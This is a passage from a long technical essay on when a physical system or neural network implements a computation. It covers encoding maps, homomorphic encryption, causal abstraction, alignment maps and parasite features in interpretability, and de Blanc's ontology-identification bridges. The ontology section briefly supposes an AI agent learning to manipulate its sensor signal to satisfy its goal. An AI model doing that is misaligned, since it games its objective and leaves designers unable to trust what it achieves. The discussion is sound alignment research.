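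Aaronson replies that a computational problem always comes with a commitment about its encodings. If encoding the water's states required solving chess problems, it would no longer be reasonable to describe the task simply as simulating a waterfall. This seems right about chess, but the argument then relies on "reasonable" much as earlier attempts to restrict the map relied on "natural". "Reasonable" may be easier to apply, since we could require that a physicist who had never heard of chess be able to write down the encoding from measurements of the water.

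A more recent proposal puts limits on both directions of translation. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, distinguish computers that people construct from systems such as brains, cells and ant colonies. An engineer chooses in advance how to read a constructed computer, whereas a scientist has to infer or impose a reading of a brain. Their decoding map φ⁻¹ is an implementation map, and their encoding map φ̂ goes the other way, picking a physical state for each state *y* of the computation. The system emulates the computation if

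> φ⁻¹(*f*(*t*, *t*′, φ̂(*y*))) = *g*(*t*, *t*′, *y*),

where *f* gives the physical system's change from time *t* to time *t*′ and *g* gives the computation's. In other words, if we encode *y*, let the system run and decode the result, we get what the computation would have given.

Wolpert and Korbel observe that people almost always assume, usually without saying so, that neither map hides a nontrivial computation. Otherwise, in the extreme case, the encoded state could already be the final answer, and the system would only have to leave it unchanged, which a rock can do. To rule this out, they suggest bounding the time or memory that a universal Turing machine needs to compute the two maps. Their main example is polynomial time. The bound also has a practical purpose, because setting up the system with a slower encoding might take too long.

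The history of P-completeness suggests that polynomial time is too generous. A polynomial-time encoder can evaluate a circuit and scratch the answer on a rock, so that the decoder only has to read it. Under this bound, the maps can still do any computation in P themselves, and only harder computations are ruled out. The framework also permits bounds on memory, and a logarithmic-space bound would exclude the rock example unless L = P.

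Wolpert and Korbel are more concerned that polynomial time may be too strict. If the computation takes longer than that, we might want the maps to be just as powerful. They suggest allowing any encoding that we could get from *g* by using a polynomial-time procedure to choose its starting state and running time. As stated, this seems to allow the extreme case again, because the procedure could pass *y* and *t*′ to *g* unchanged. Then φ̂(*y*) = *g*(*t*, *t*′, *y*), which is the final answer.

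Requiring the map to use little computing power still doesn't single out one computation. A universal computer takes a program and data as input. If we consider only the inputs that start with a particular chess program, we can regard the computer as a chess machine, and the same goes for any other program. Wolpert and Korbel use this to prove that many physical systems can be viewed as performing infinitely many computations. Their result is much less troubling than Putnam's, because somebody still has to load the program, and the machine then runs it.

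### Computers that work on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing with encrypted data without decrypting it, raises the opposite problem, because it involves real computers that are extremely hard to interpret. Suppose you want to add 5 and 7 on someone else's computer without revealing the numbers. You add the secret numbers 20 and 31 to them and send 25 and 38. The computer returns 63, and you subtract 51 to get 12. This method works only for addition, but fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, works for any computation. The Internet Society's *Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) mentions a proposal to use it to scan encrypted data for illegal content, and warns that some claims about the technology are unrealistic.

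The output looks like gibberish to anyone without the key. Whether the limit admits such a computer depends on which cost we measure:

- Somebody who has the key can decrypt each state quickly. An implementation map with the key written into it is therefore short and cheap to use.
- Somebody who has only the physical state would take an impractically long time to find that map, if the encryption is secure.

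Nobody has proved that it is secure, since a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%.

It seems wrong to limit the computing power needed to find the map, because a computer working out a company's payroll on encrypted data would then stop doing payroll when the last copy of the key was lost, even though nothing in the computer had changed. Limiting only the computing power needed to use the map avoids this problem, and the computer still doesn't count as performing every computation, as long as the keys are short. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ keys of 1,000 bits, so they give at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ interpretations of the computer's history. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible histories of a million bits, so a computation picked in advance would almost never be among those interpretations. The addition trick is different because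 its secret numbers are as long as the data. By choosing them afterwards, we can make 63 stand for any answer we like, just as Putnam could with the states of a rock.

Aaronson wondered in 2011 what this kind of encryption implies for debates about the meaning of computations. In a later talk, *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, he asked whether an encrypted simulation of a person would be conscious if somebody had lost the key. Jessica Taylor (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that it probably would:

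1. Assume that a computer running a suitable program, such as an emulation of a brain, can be conscious.
2. Encrypt the computation and keep the key nearby. We can still decrypt the results, so the encryption is only one more layer of software, and the computer should still be conscious.
3. Move the key away a centimetre at a time until it is a light-year off. It is hard to believe that consciousness stops at some particular centimetre.
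4. Destroy the key. What a computer experiences here should not depend on an event a light-year away that makes no difference to it.

The encrypted mind then knows things, such as what it is experiencing, that nobody could work out from the physical facts in a reasonable time, even with a quantum computer. Taylor sees three possibilities: mental facts might be infeasible to work out even from all of reality, reality might have more computing power than physics, or reality might contain more information than physics. Taylor favours the second or third, and thinks either would make strict physicalism false.

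Taylor ends with the triviality problem and mentions a proposal by Jeff Buechner to allow only computationally realistic interpretations. This would exclude, for example, interpreting a rock as solving the halting problem, which no computer can solve. Whether it would also exclude Taylor's encrypted mind depends on what "realistic" means. If an outsider must be able to find the interpretation, the mind stops existing when the key does, contrary to the fourth step. If the interpretation only has to take little computation to use, the mind is allowed, because a short key that decrypts it exists as a mathematical object whether or not anybody has a copy.

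### Why the interpreter's costs should matter

A commenter on Taylor's post objected that the argument confuses what physics determines with what an observer can work out. The exact state of the air and the light fixes how a rainbow looks to somebody. There may be no efficient way to calculate that appearance from the state, yet we don't conclude that rainbows go beyond physics. Taylor replied that it isn't clear that a rainbow is hard to reconstruct in the relevant sense, whereas encryption is designed to make reconstruction hard. This is a fair point about rainbows, but it doesn't answer the main objection.

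One can raise the same objection against Aaronson. It would be strange if faster computers, or a cleverer way to translate chess positions, changed what a waterfall was computing, since the waterfall itself would behave as before.

The complaint is convincing if the limit depends on what a particular person can compute. But Aaronson's conjecture compares what a class of algorithms can do with the waterfall to what the same class can do without it, and neither depends on anyone's resources. If there is no difference, the algorithms were doing the computing. On this reading, the map's power matters because a powerful map makes the comparison useless, as with the first attempt to define P-completeness. Somebody still has to choose the class of algorithms, and the answer will sometimes depend on that choice. Once the class is chosen, the answer is as objective as any other fact about what an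 object contributes.

### A bucket that recognises words

Water does sometimes contribute to a computation. In *Pattern Recognition in a Bucket* (2003), Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka of the University of Sussex used ripples to process speech. The *List of Physical Visualizations* describes a transparent tank of water hung over an overhead projector, with four LEGO motors that shook the water according to the input. A camera recorded the ripples and sent the data to a perceptron, a very simple artificial neural network.

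A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. It cannot compute exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. To see why, let the weights be *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold θ.

- The answer for 0, 0 must be no, so θ is at least 0.
- The answers for 1, 0 and 0, 1 must be yes, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both greater than θ.
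- Then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2θ, and so greater than θ, which makes the answer for 1, 1 yes when it should be no.

The perceptron could solve the problem with the water in between because waves from different motors interfere, which lets the perceptron give weight to patterns that appear only when both inputs are on. It also distinguished spoken "zero" from spoken "one" much more accurately with the water than without it.

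This applies Aaronson's rule on a small scale, without relying on an unproved conjecture. The readout is provably too weak to compute exclusive-or from the two inputs, so the rest of the equipment must contribute something. By contrast, Godfrey-Smith's bucket of water could act as a Coke machine only because its detector already had the right response to every series of coins. Fernando and Sojakka's perceptron had to learn its weights from examples, so part of what it takes to recognise a word is in the readout. But no amount of training would let a perceptron compute exclusive-or from the two inputs alone. If Fernando and Sojakka had used a large neural network instead, we would have learned much less about the water from its success. For the same reason, researchers have limited the alignment maps they use to interpret neural networks.

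Aaronson's conjecture and his rule about weak reductions also lead to different conclusions about the bucket. A digital program can compute exclusive-or with a few extra gates, so an equally good program, with similar time and memory requirements, can do without the water. The water therefore hardly matters under the conjecture, but it matters a great deal under the rule, which allows only a weak readout. The rule seems to describe this experiment better, since the water did something that the perceptron could not.

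Engineers now call this method reservoir computing. They leave a complicated system untrained and train only a simple readout. The Conversation's *Researchers built an analogue computer that uses water waves* describes a later machine that forecasts chaotic series, and explains the idea with rainfall. After each rainy day you throw a stone into a bucket of water, a big one for heavy rain and a small one for light rain. The waves mix with those from earlier stones, and you read a prediction from the state of the water. Like the lamp's paper strip, the water keeps some trace of past inputs. The strip stores them side by side, so the map has to combine them, but the waves combine them before anybody takes a reading.

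Mathematicians have constructed idealised fluid flows that they describe as Turing-complete. In these flows, a Turing machine halts on a given input if and only if the fluid's path from a certain starting point enters a certain region. Wolpert and Korbel point out that such a flow does not emulate the machine in their sense, because there is no map from the fluid's states to the machine's intermediate steps, and the flow doesn't give the machine's output. To find the output, you could set up a separate flow for every possible answer, but you would need a second system to monitor them all and identify the one that halted.

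## The same triviality result in neural networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which algorithm a trained neural network carries out. They also have to choose a map from physical states to the steps of an algorithm, but they can test their choices by experiment. A neural network is a series of layers of neurons. Each layer calculates a list of numbers, called activations, with one for each neuron, from the activations of the layer before, using weights adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every activation, change any of them and run the network again, which nobody can do with a rock or a brain.

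### Swapping activations between two runs

A common test case is the hierarchical equality task. The network receives two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. The answer is no for (star, star) and (sun, cloud), because only the first pair matches, and yes for (star, moon) and (sun, cloud), because neither pair matches. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, B₁ for whether the first pair matches and B₂ for whether the second does, and answers yes if they are equal.

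Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-made network for this task. In a version that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, the first hidden layer has these neurons:

> max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃).

If *x*₁ and *x*₂ match, the first two neurons are both 0. Otherwise one of them is 1. So we can map the first two neurons to B₁ and the last two to B₂. Let *a* be the sum of the first two and *b* the sum of the last two. The remaining layers calculate

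> max(0, |*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*)),

which is 0 if *a* and *b* are equal and 0.01 if they differ. We read an output of 0 as yes.

We can check the map with an interchange intervention. We run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, copy some activations from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish. Then we make the corresponding change in the algorithm and compare the outputs.

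| Run | First hidden layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Source: 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base, with the first two neurons from the source | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | yes |

In the algorithm, the swap replaces the base's B₁ ("match") with the source's B₁ ("no match"). The base's B₂ is also "no match", so the algorithm's answer changes to yes. The network's answer also changes to yes, although neither input gives a yes by itself.

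An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the two always have matching effects. If *i* is an intervention on the network, ω(*i*) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ maps the network's states to the algorithm's, then

> τ(the network's state after *i*) = the algorithm's state after ω(*i*).

Here τ is an implementation map, and the condition is close to Chalmers's demand for strong conditionals and separate components. Researchers usually test the condition on a large sample of swaps. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

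### Alignment maps

Trained networks are rarely as tidy as the hand-made one. Suppose one neuron holds *u* + *v* and another holds *u* − *v*. Neither neuron holds *u*, but half their sum is *u* and half their difference is *v*. We could swap *u* between two runs by first changing to these coordinates.

An alignment map is an invertible function φ that makes such a change of coordinates for a whole layer. A swap now has three steps:

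1. Apply φ to the layer's activations in the base run and the source run.
2. Replace the base's coordinates for the chosen variable with the source's.
3. Apply φ⁻¹ to get back to ordinary activations, and let the network continue from there.

Distributed alignment search finds φ by training. It makes many swaps and adjusts φ until the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's, keeping the network's weights fixed. Geiger and colleagues report that, for a network that had learned hierarchical equality, no grouping of individual neurons matched the algorithm, but a rotation of the layer's coordinates did.

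The search uses the algorithm's answers to choose the map φ, so a flexible enough φ might learn to supply those answers itself, as Putnam's map did for the rock.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can always happen if φ may be any invertible function. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
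- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so each layer preserves all the information about the input.
- In every layer, for each possible output, some activations would make the network give that output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network. The theorem covers swaps that use values from runs on real inputs, including runs with earlier swaps.

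The proof goes through the network layer by layer. In outline, it builds φ as follows:

1. Only countably many activation states can arise in a layer, and there are uncountably many real numbers. So we can choose φ to make every single coordinate identify the layer's complete state.
2. To find the value of B₁, look up the state that B₁'s coordinate identifies, and work out what B₁ should be for it.
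3. A swap mixes coordinates from different runs. If no ordinary run produces a certain mixture, we are free to choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. Work out the algorithm's answer after that swap, and choose activations that make the network give this answer.
4. Use the spare coordinates to carry information about earlier variables into the next layer.

The third step always has enough activations to choose from. A small change to the activations usually doesn't change the output, so uncountably many activations produce each output, and there are only countably many mixtures.

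Suppose B₁'s coordinate identifies the source input star, moon, sun, sun, and the other coordinates identify the base input star, star, sun, cloud. The source's first pair doesn't match and neither does the base's second pair, so the algorithm outputs yes. We therefore let φ⁻¹ map this mixture of coordinates to activations that produce a yes. The network doesn't have to compare anything after the swap, because φ⁻¹ has already made the comparison.

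Each coordinate in this proof works like Chalmers's input memory. In his system of components that copy one another, the records outgrew the universe, but a real number can hold any record because it has infinitely many digits. Computers store each activation in a limited number of bits. A 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, far fewer than the number of possible paragraphs, so a computer could not store the map that the proof describes.

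The other assumptions look more realistic. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely satisfy the second before training, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice. The fifth makes the theorem resemble Putnam's result for automata with inputs and outputs. Putnam's map covered only one history, but the theorem's map also covers what would happen after any permitted swap.

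### What trained maps can match

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but it might be impossible to learn one from examples. To find out, Sutter and colleagues tested three kinds of alignment map:

- The identity map uses the neurons as they are, and a search chooses which neurons stand for which variable.
- A linear map is essentially a rotation of the layer's coordinates, though it may also reflect them.
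- A nonlinear map is itself a small neural network, built so that it can run backwards.

They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on hierarchical equality, and it answered more than 99% of cases correctly. The identity map generally matched the two-variable algorithm worst. Linear maps did well in the early layers but much worse in the third, which might suggest that the network no longer represents the two equalities as separate variables there. Nonlinear maps matched almost perfectly in every layer, so they gave no sign of this change. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

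None of the three kinds of map worked for one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object and then calculates the answer in a single step. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, roughly what guessing would achieve, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. The activations apparently still contained the information, because 1.28 million different inputs all produced different activations. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on only 1,000 examples, it matched more than 99% of them. With 1.28 million examples, it could not get above 55%, even on the examples it had trained on. The map was probably too small to memorise so many cases, so limits on its size exclude some matches in practice.

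The experiments with language models used a task called indirect object identification. The model has to continue a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", where the right answer is Anna. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABBA, as here, or ABAB. It answers with the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB. If we swap in the variable's value from an ABAB sentence, the answer above should change from Anna to Ben.

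The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models, and had between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. A random model cannot do the task, so the fifth assumption of the theorem does not hold for it. Its layers apparently preserve enough information about the sentence for the map to compute the pattern, and the map can then produce activations that lead to the right name.

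The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. A nonlinear map with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly both before and after that point. Maps with one or two layers matched it perfectly only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. So as the model learns the task, simpler and simpler maps are enough to match it to the algorithm. We would expect this if the network gradually took over computation that the map had been doing, and it is good evidence that the complexity of the map matters.

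Sutter and colleagues also trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names. The map no longer matched the random model. For the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map still fairly accurate. The map for the random model worked only for cases like those used to build it, just as Putnam's map had no entry for 12:07.

### Accepting the theorem

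Geiger and colleagues discuss Putnam and Searle, and regard the new theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. In their own account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system under some translation from an agreed class. The theorem threatens this account because, if the class contains every invertible function, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task that fits in the network.

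They are inclined to accept this. In their view, a causal explanation tells us what would change a system's behaviour and how to control it. Even a very contrived alignment map does that, because it specifies how to make the network respond as the algorithm would to a change in any of the algorithm's variables. So they think such a map is enough for the network to implement the algorithm, but that not every true claim about implementation explains much.

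They illustrate the difference with another circuit for hierarchical equality, which has two intermediate variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ calculates the final answer from all four inputs in one step. No part of the circuit stores whether the second pair matches, but we can define B₂ as "D₁ and D₂ are equal", which always has the right value. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is no, the second pair cannot match, and D₁ and D₂ differ. This change of variables is invertible, so the circuit implements the algorithm with B₁ and B₂. But to change B₁ alone, we have to set D₁ to a fixed value and also give D₂ a new rule that depends only on the second pair.

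Many people would feel that this circuit doesn't really use the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues attribute this feeling to our standards for good explanations. Suppose a child succeeds at the task with shapes and smiling or frowning faces, and we explain this by saying that the child compares each pair and then compares the results. We would expect the child to succeed with arrows too, once the child can tell up from down. If the variables are native to how a system works, new objects will probably lead to the right values, but a contrived map gives us no reason to expect this.

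The test with new names supports their argument, since it distinguished the trained model from the random one. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle new versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

This position is similar to that of Curtis-Trudel, who also accepts every map and asks which ones are useful, but it has the advantage of a standard that researchers can measure. Later experiments showed, however, that passing the test on new inputs does not guarantee that the network uses the variable.

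### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports spurious matches that need only linear maps. Its example starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Suppose a direction in one of the model's layers, meaning a weighted sum of the activations, controls whether the verb is singular or plural. We then add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

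Let *g* be the inert neuron's activation and *n* the value along the number direction. Suppose the verb is plural when *n* is above 0. An alignment map can use *g* + *n* and *g* − *n* as its coordinates, which is a rotation with a reflection, apart from scale. The values of *n* in this table are invented.

| Sentence | *g* | *n* | *g* + *n* | *g* − *n* | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man …" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | singular |
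| Source: "The woman …" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | singular |
| Base, with *g* + *n* from the source | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | plural |

The two sentences differ only in *g*, which has no effect. But swapping *g* + *n* changes *n* too, and the verb becomes plural. A researcher who saw only the result of the swap might conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to determine the verb's number. The paper calls such a spurious match a parasite feature.

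If a linear map swaps a single coordinate, the new activations are always

> **h**′ = **h**ᵇ + (**r** · (**h**ˢ − **h**ᵇ)) **w**,

where **h**ᵇ and **h**ˢ are the base and source activations. The map measures how the two runs differ along the direction **r**, and moves the base run by that amount along **w**. With a rotation, **r** and **w** have to be the same direction, so the map needs a compromise such as *g* + *n*. A general linear map can measure the difference in *g* and make a change of almost any size in *n*.

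Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs by some feature, a different direction controls the output, and the inputs in each group are close enough together along the first direction. The map exists whether or not the network ever uses the feature to control that output. They also prove a version for rotations, which requires the groups to be farther apart.

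Directions like these are common in real models. The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the coordinates, so the maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps made Pythia's choice of a singular or plural verb depend on whether the subject was masculine or feminine. They had the same effect in Qwen2-1.5B, where the best swap using such a map multiplied the odds of the intended kind of verb by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, plain rotations did as well as the more flexible maps, and both multiplied the odds by about 12. So restricting researchers to rotations might not exclude parasites either.

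Nobody would seriously propose that a model makes verbs agree with gender, but a model could plausibly carry a one when it adds, which makes addition a more worrying case. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but none in 18 + 11 = 29. If we swap the "no carry" from the second sum into the first, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find the carry with rotations. The slightly more flexible maps produced the expected changes, but three further tests suggest that these maps picked out a parasite instead of the carry.

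A real carry changes the sum by 10, and there is no reason for it to change the sum by, say, 7. The first test used maps trained to make the same carry information raise or lower the sum by amounts from 1 to 9 instead. Every amount worked at least 96.6% of the time.

In the second, Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional part of the activations that the map had found. The model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random parts of the same size, accuracy averaged 99.12%, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The drop was slightly larger than random removal usually caused, but far too small if addition depended on that part, unless other parts of the model made up for the loss.

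The remaining test moved the activations to many points in the same two-dimensional space and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one direction, but the answer changed along a perpendicular direction. For real subject-verb agreement, the activations for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

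Accurate swaps are therefore not enough to establish that the model uses the variable. Llama might still carry ones, but store the carry in a nonlinear form or somewhere else.

Another experiment makes it harder to rely on new inputs alone. The model read a sentence about food or entertainment and then judged whether the sentiment was positive or negative. Normally the adjectives should decide this, but the maps made the topic decide it, so that swapping "breakfast" for "concert" could change the judgement. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives absent from the training sentences, and the swaps still made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The model really represents the general distinction between food and entertainment, which extends easily to new words. The map adds a connection between that distinction and the sentiment.

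These maps also seem to satisfy the limits on complexity. They need no long table, and they pass Aaronson's rule that the map should be too weak to solve the problem alone, because measuring a difference along one direction is not nearly enough to add numbers. The model therefore has to contribute most of what happens after a swap. The limits lack a condition closer to the mechanistic account. If a model uses the carry, some part of the model itself should turn a change in the carry into a change in the answer, but with a parasite feature the alignment map makes that connection.

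### Choosing a class of maps

Linear maps have some physical justification. A layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can easily pick out information that lies along a direction. Many interpretability researchers accept the linear representation hypothesis, that networks generally store concepts along directions. But some language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and some small recurrent networks store a symbol's position in the size of the activations. Sutter and colleagues point out that we cannot test the hypothesis with a method that already assumes it. They felt drawn to the hypothesis because the linear maps improved along with the language model, but could not turn this intuition into an argument.

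Another option is to use the neurons as they are. This leaves very little freedom, because there are only 12,870 ways to choose 8 neurons out of 16, whereas a rotation can vary continuously. The neurons are also special because the nonlinear step in a layer usually acts on each one separately. The standard objection is that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one image-recognition network.

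Even if every neuron had only one function, several neurons might share it, and an algorithm's variable could still be spread across many neurons. The identity map did poorly on hierarchical equality. The parasite example started from an inert neuron with a clear meaning.

We could also compare maps by weighing their accuracy against their complexity. But if a linear map matches 90% of swaps and a two-layer map matches all of them, it isn't obvious which is better evidence about the network. Researchers had a similar dispute about probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn the task instead of detecting what the network represents. Some researchers measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and others measured its description length, as Millhouse would for an implementation map. According to Sutter and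 colleagues, who recount this history, these proposals never settled the dispute.

Even a good choice of maps may not lead to a single algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) showed that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. This is sometimes harmless. For example, one algorithm for hierarchical equality has both B₁ and B₂, and another has only B₁ and does the rest in one step. Both can be true of the same network, because the second is a less detailed description of the first. The problem is more serious if two algorithms can't both be right about which variables the network uses. Researchers then can't choose between them by checking whether outputs match after swaps, and need other evidence, such as what happens when they remove the parts that each algorithm relies on.

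## Carrying values from one world model to another

Interpretability researchers choose a map to understand a network. An artificial agent that replaces its model of the world needs a similar map to know what to aim for, because its utility function assigns values only to the old model's states. The problem arises even for goals that seem easy to define. *Ontology identification* describes an AI meant to make as much diamond as possible, measured by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the AI's representation of carbon atoms may change as it learns more physics.

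Defining the goal by what the agent's sensors register would avoid the problem, since the sensors stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, and a sensor signal is only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate. De Blanc therefore sets out a procedure for finding a bridge, a map from the states of one model to the states of another.

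### De Blanc's two models

Both of de Blanc's models have finitely many hidden states, which the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends only on the new state. The move and the observation may both involve chance, so a model consists of a table *Tˣ* of transition probabilities for each action *x*, and a table *A* that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model has *T*₀ˣ and *A*₀, and the new one has *T*₁ˣ and *A*₁.

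The bridge φ maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to. De Blanc wants φ to depend on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. φ should match states exactly when the models have the same structure, and almost exactly when their structures are nearly the same.

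To measure this, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new one. It need not be an exact inverse. If the two maps are good, we can use either model to simulate the other. For example, to predict what action *x* does in the new model, we translate the present state into the old model, apply the old model's rule for *x*, and translate the result back. The composite φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ should therefore be close to *T*₁ˣ. The procedure chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make the following sum as small as possible:

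> Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹).

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over all the states. It is zero if the approximation is perfect, and infinite if the approximation rules out something that can happen. (The paper's formula has an extra map in each of the two observation terms. The tables would then have the wrong sizes to multiply, and the paper's text describes the version above.)

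De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It got stuck in several different places, and the best of ten attempts gave this bridge, with the probabilities rounded:

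| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility | Utility if the goal had been old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the same bridge. It seems a sensible compromise for a goal with no exact counterpart in the longer corridor. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same actions and sensors.

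### What an unrestricted bridge can do

Suppose we drop de Blanc's criterion and allow any bridge. The simplest way to make the goal trivial, as with the temperature goal earlier, is to map every new state to a valued old state. Here, that means mapping all five squares to the old right end.

Putnam's recipe gives a less obvious mapping. Suppose the new model includes a clock, and the agent's wheels are broken, so it stays at the left end however often it tries to move right. We can map "left end, clock at 1" to old square 1, "left end, clock at 2" to old square 2, and so on. Each time the agent tries to move right, the bridge maps its new state to the next square to the right, as the old model's rule requires. When the clock reaches 4, the bridge places the agent at the right end of the old corridor, with a utility of 1, although the agent has not moved.

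If we choose a run of the old model that ends in the most valuable state it can reach, the same method makes any history that never repeats a state count as success.

De Blanc's criterion excludes both bridges. When the clock is at 2, the new model predicts that the agent will see the left end. The bridge places the agent on old square 2, where it would see neither end, so the divergence is infinite. The bridge that maps every square to the right end fails in the same way.

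### Two readings of a counter

Other cases are harder. In this example, which isn't de Blanc's, an agent's old model has two states, "diamond", with a utility of 1, and "none", with a utility of 0. The agent can toggle, which switches the state, or wait, which changes nothing. In the new model, the world is a counter that cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3. Toggling advances the counter by one, and waiting leaves it alone.

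| Counter | After a toggle | Even read as "diamond" | Utility | Odd read as "diamond" | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | diamond | 1 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | none | 0 | diamond | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | diamond | 1 | none | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | none | 0 | diamond | 1 |

There are sixteen ways to map the four counter values to the two old states, and only these two agree with the old model about every action. But they disagree about the value of every state, so an agent that uses the wrong one will try to get rid of diamonds.

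None of the limits on implementation maps helps to choose between the two readings. The strong conditionals hold under both, for every counter value and every action. One reading is a test for whether the counter is even and the other for whether it is odd, so they have descriptions of about the same length and take about the same computation. The physical, causal and mechanistic restrictions concern which states belong together, and both readings group 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, differing only in which group gets which name. That difference doesn't matter for an account of computation, because an automaton with its two states renamed is still the same automaton, but it matters here because the utility depends on the name.

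De Blanc's requirement that names should not matter guarantees the tie. If we ignore observations, both readings score 8 bits. The old model can't distinguish 0 from 2 or 1 from 3, so it leaves one bit of uncertainty about the next counter value for each of the eight combinations of value and action. More generally, suppose σ is a permutation of the old model's states that leaves all its rules unchanged. If φ is a good bridge, then applying φ and then σ gives an equally good bridge that may assign completely different utilities.

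A different set of actions could break the tie. If the agent had an action "insert" that always led to "diamond", swapping the two names would violate the old model's rule. Actions likewise distinguish the two ends of de Blanc's corridor, even without the observations, because moving right always leads towards the same end.

Observations can break the tie too. Suppose the old model predicts a sparkle in "diamond" and darkness in "none", and in the new model the agent sees a sparkle when the counter is at 0 or 2. The even reading then predicts every observation correctly, while the odd reading predicts every one incorrectly and has an infinite divergence. An imperfect sensor can also break the tie. If it is right 90% of the time in both models, the observation terms come to 0 bits for the even reading and about 15 bits for the odd one.

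### Bridges that read the agent's records

Tying states to observations solves the problem of the counter, but some bridges match the observations without giving the agent the information it needs. In another invented example, the agent has the same old model, and its new model includes a room with a real diamond, a camera and a log. The agent writes an entry in the log every time it toggles, which moves the diamond into or out of the room. One bridge doesn't use the room. It starts the old model in "diamond" and changes its state once for each log entry.

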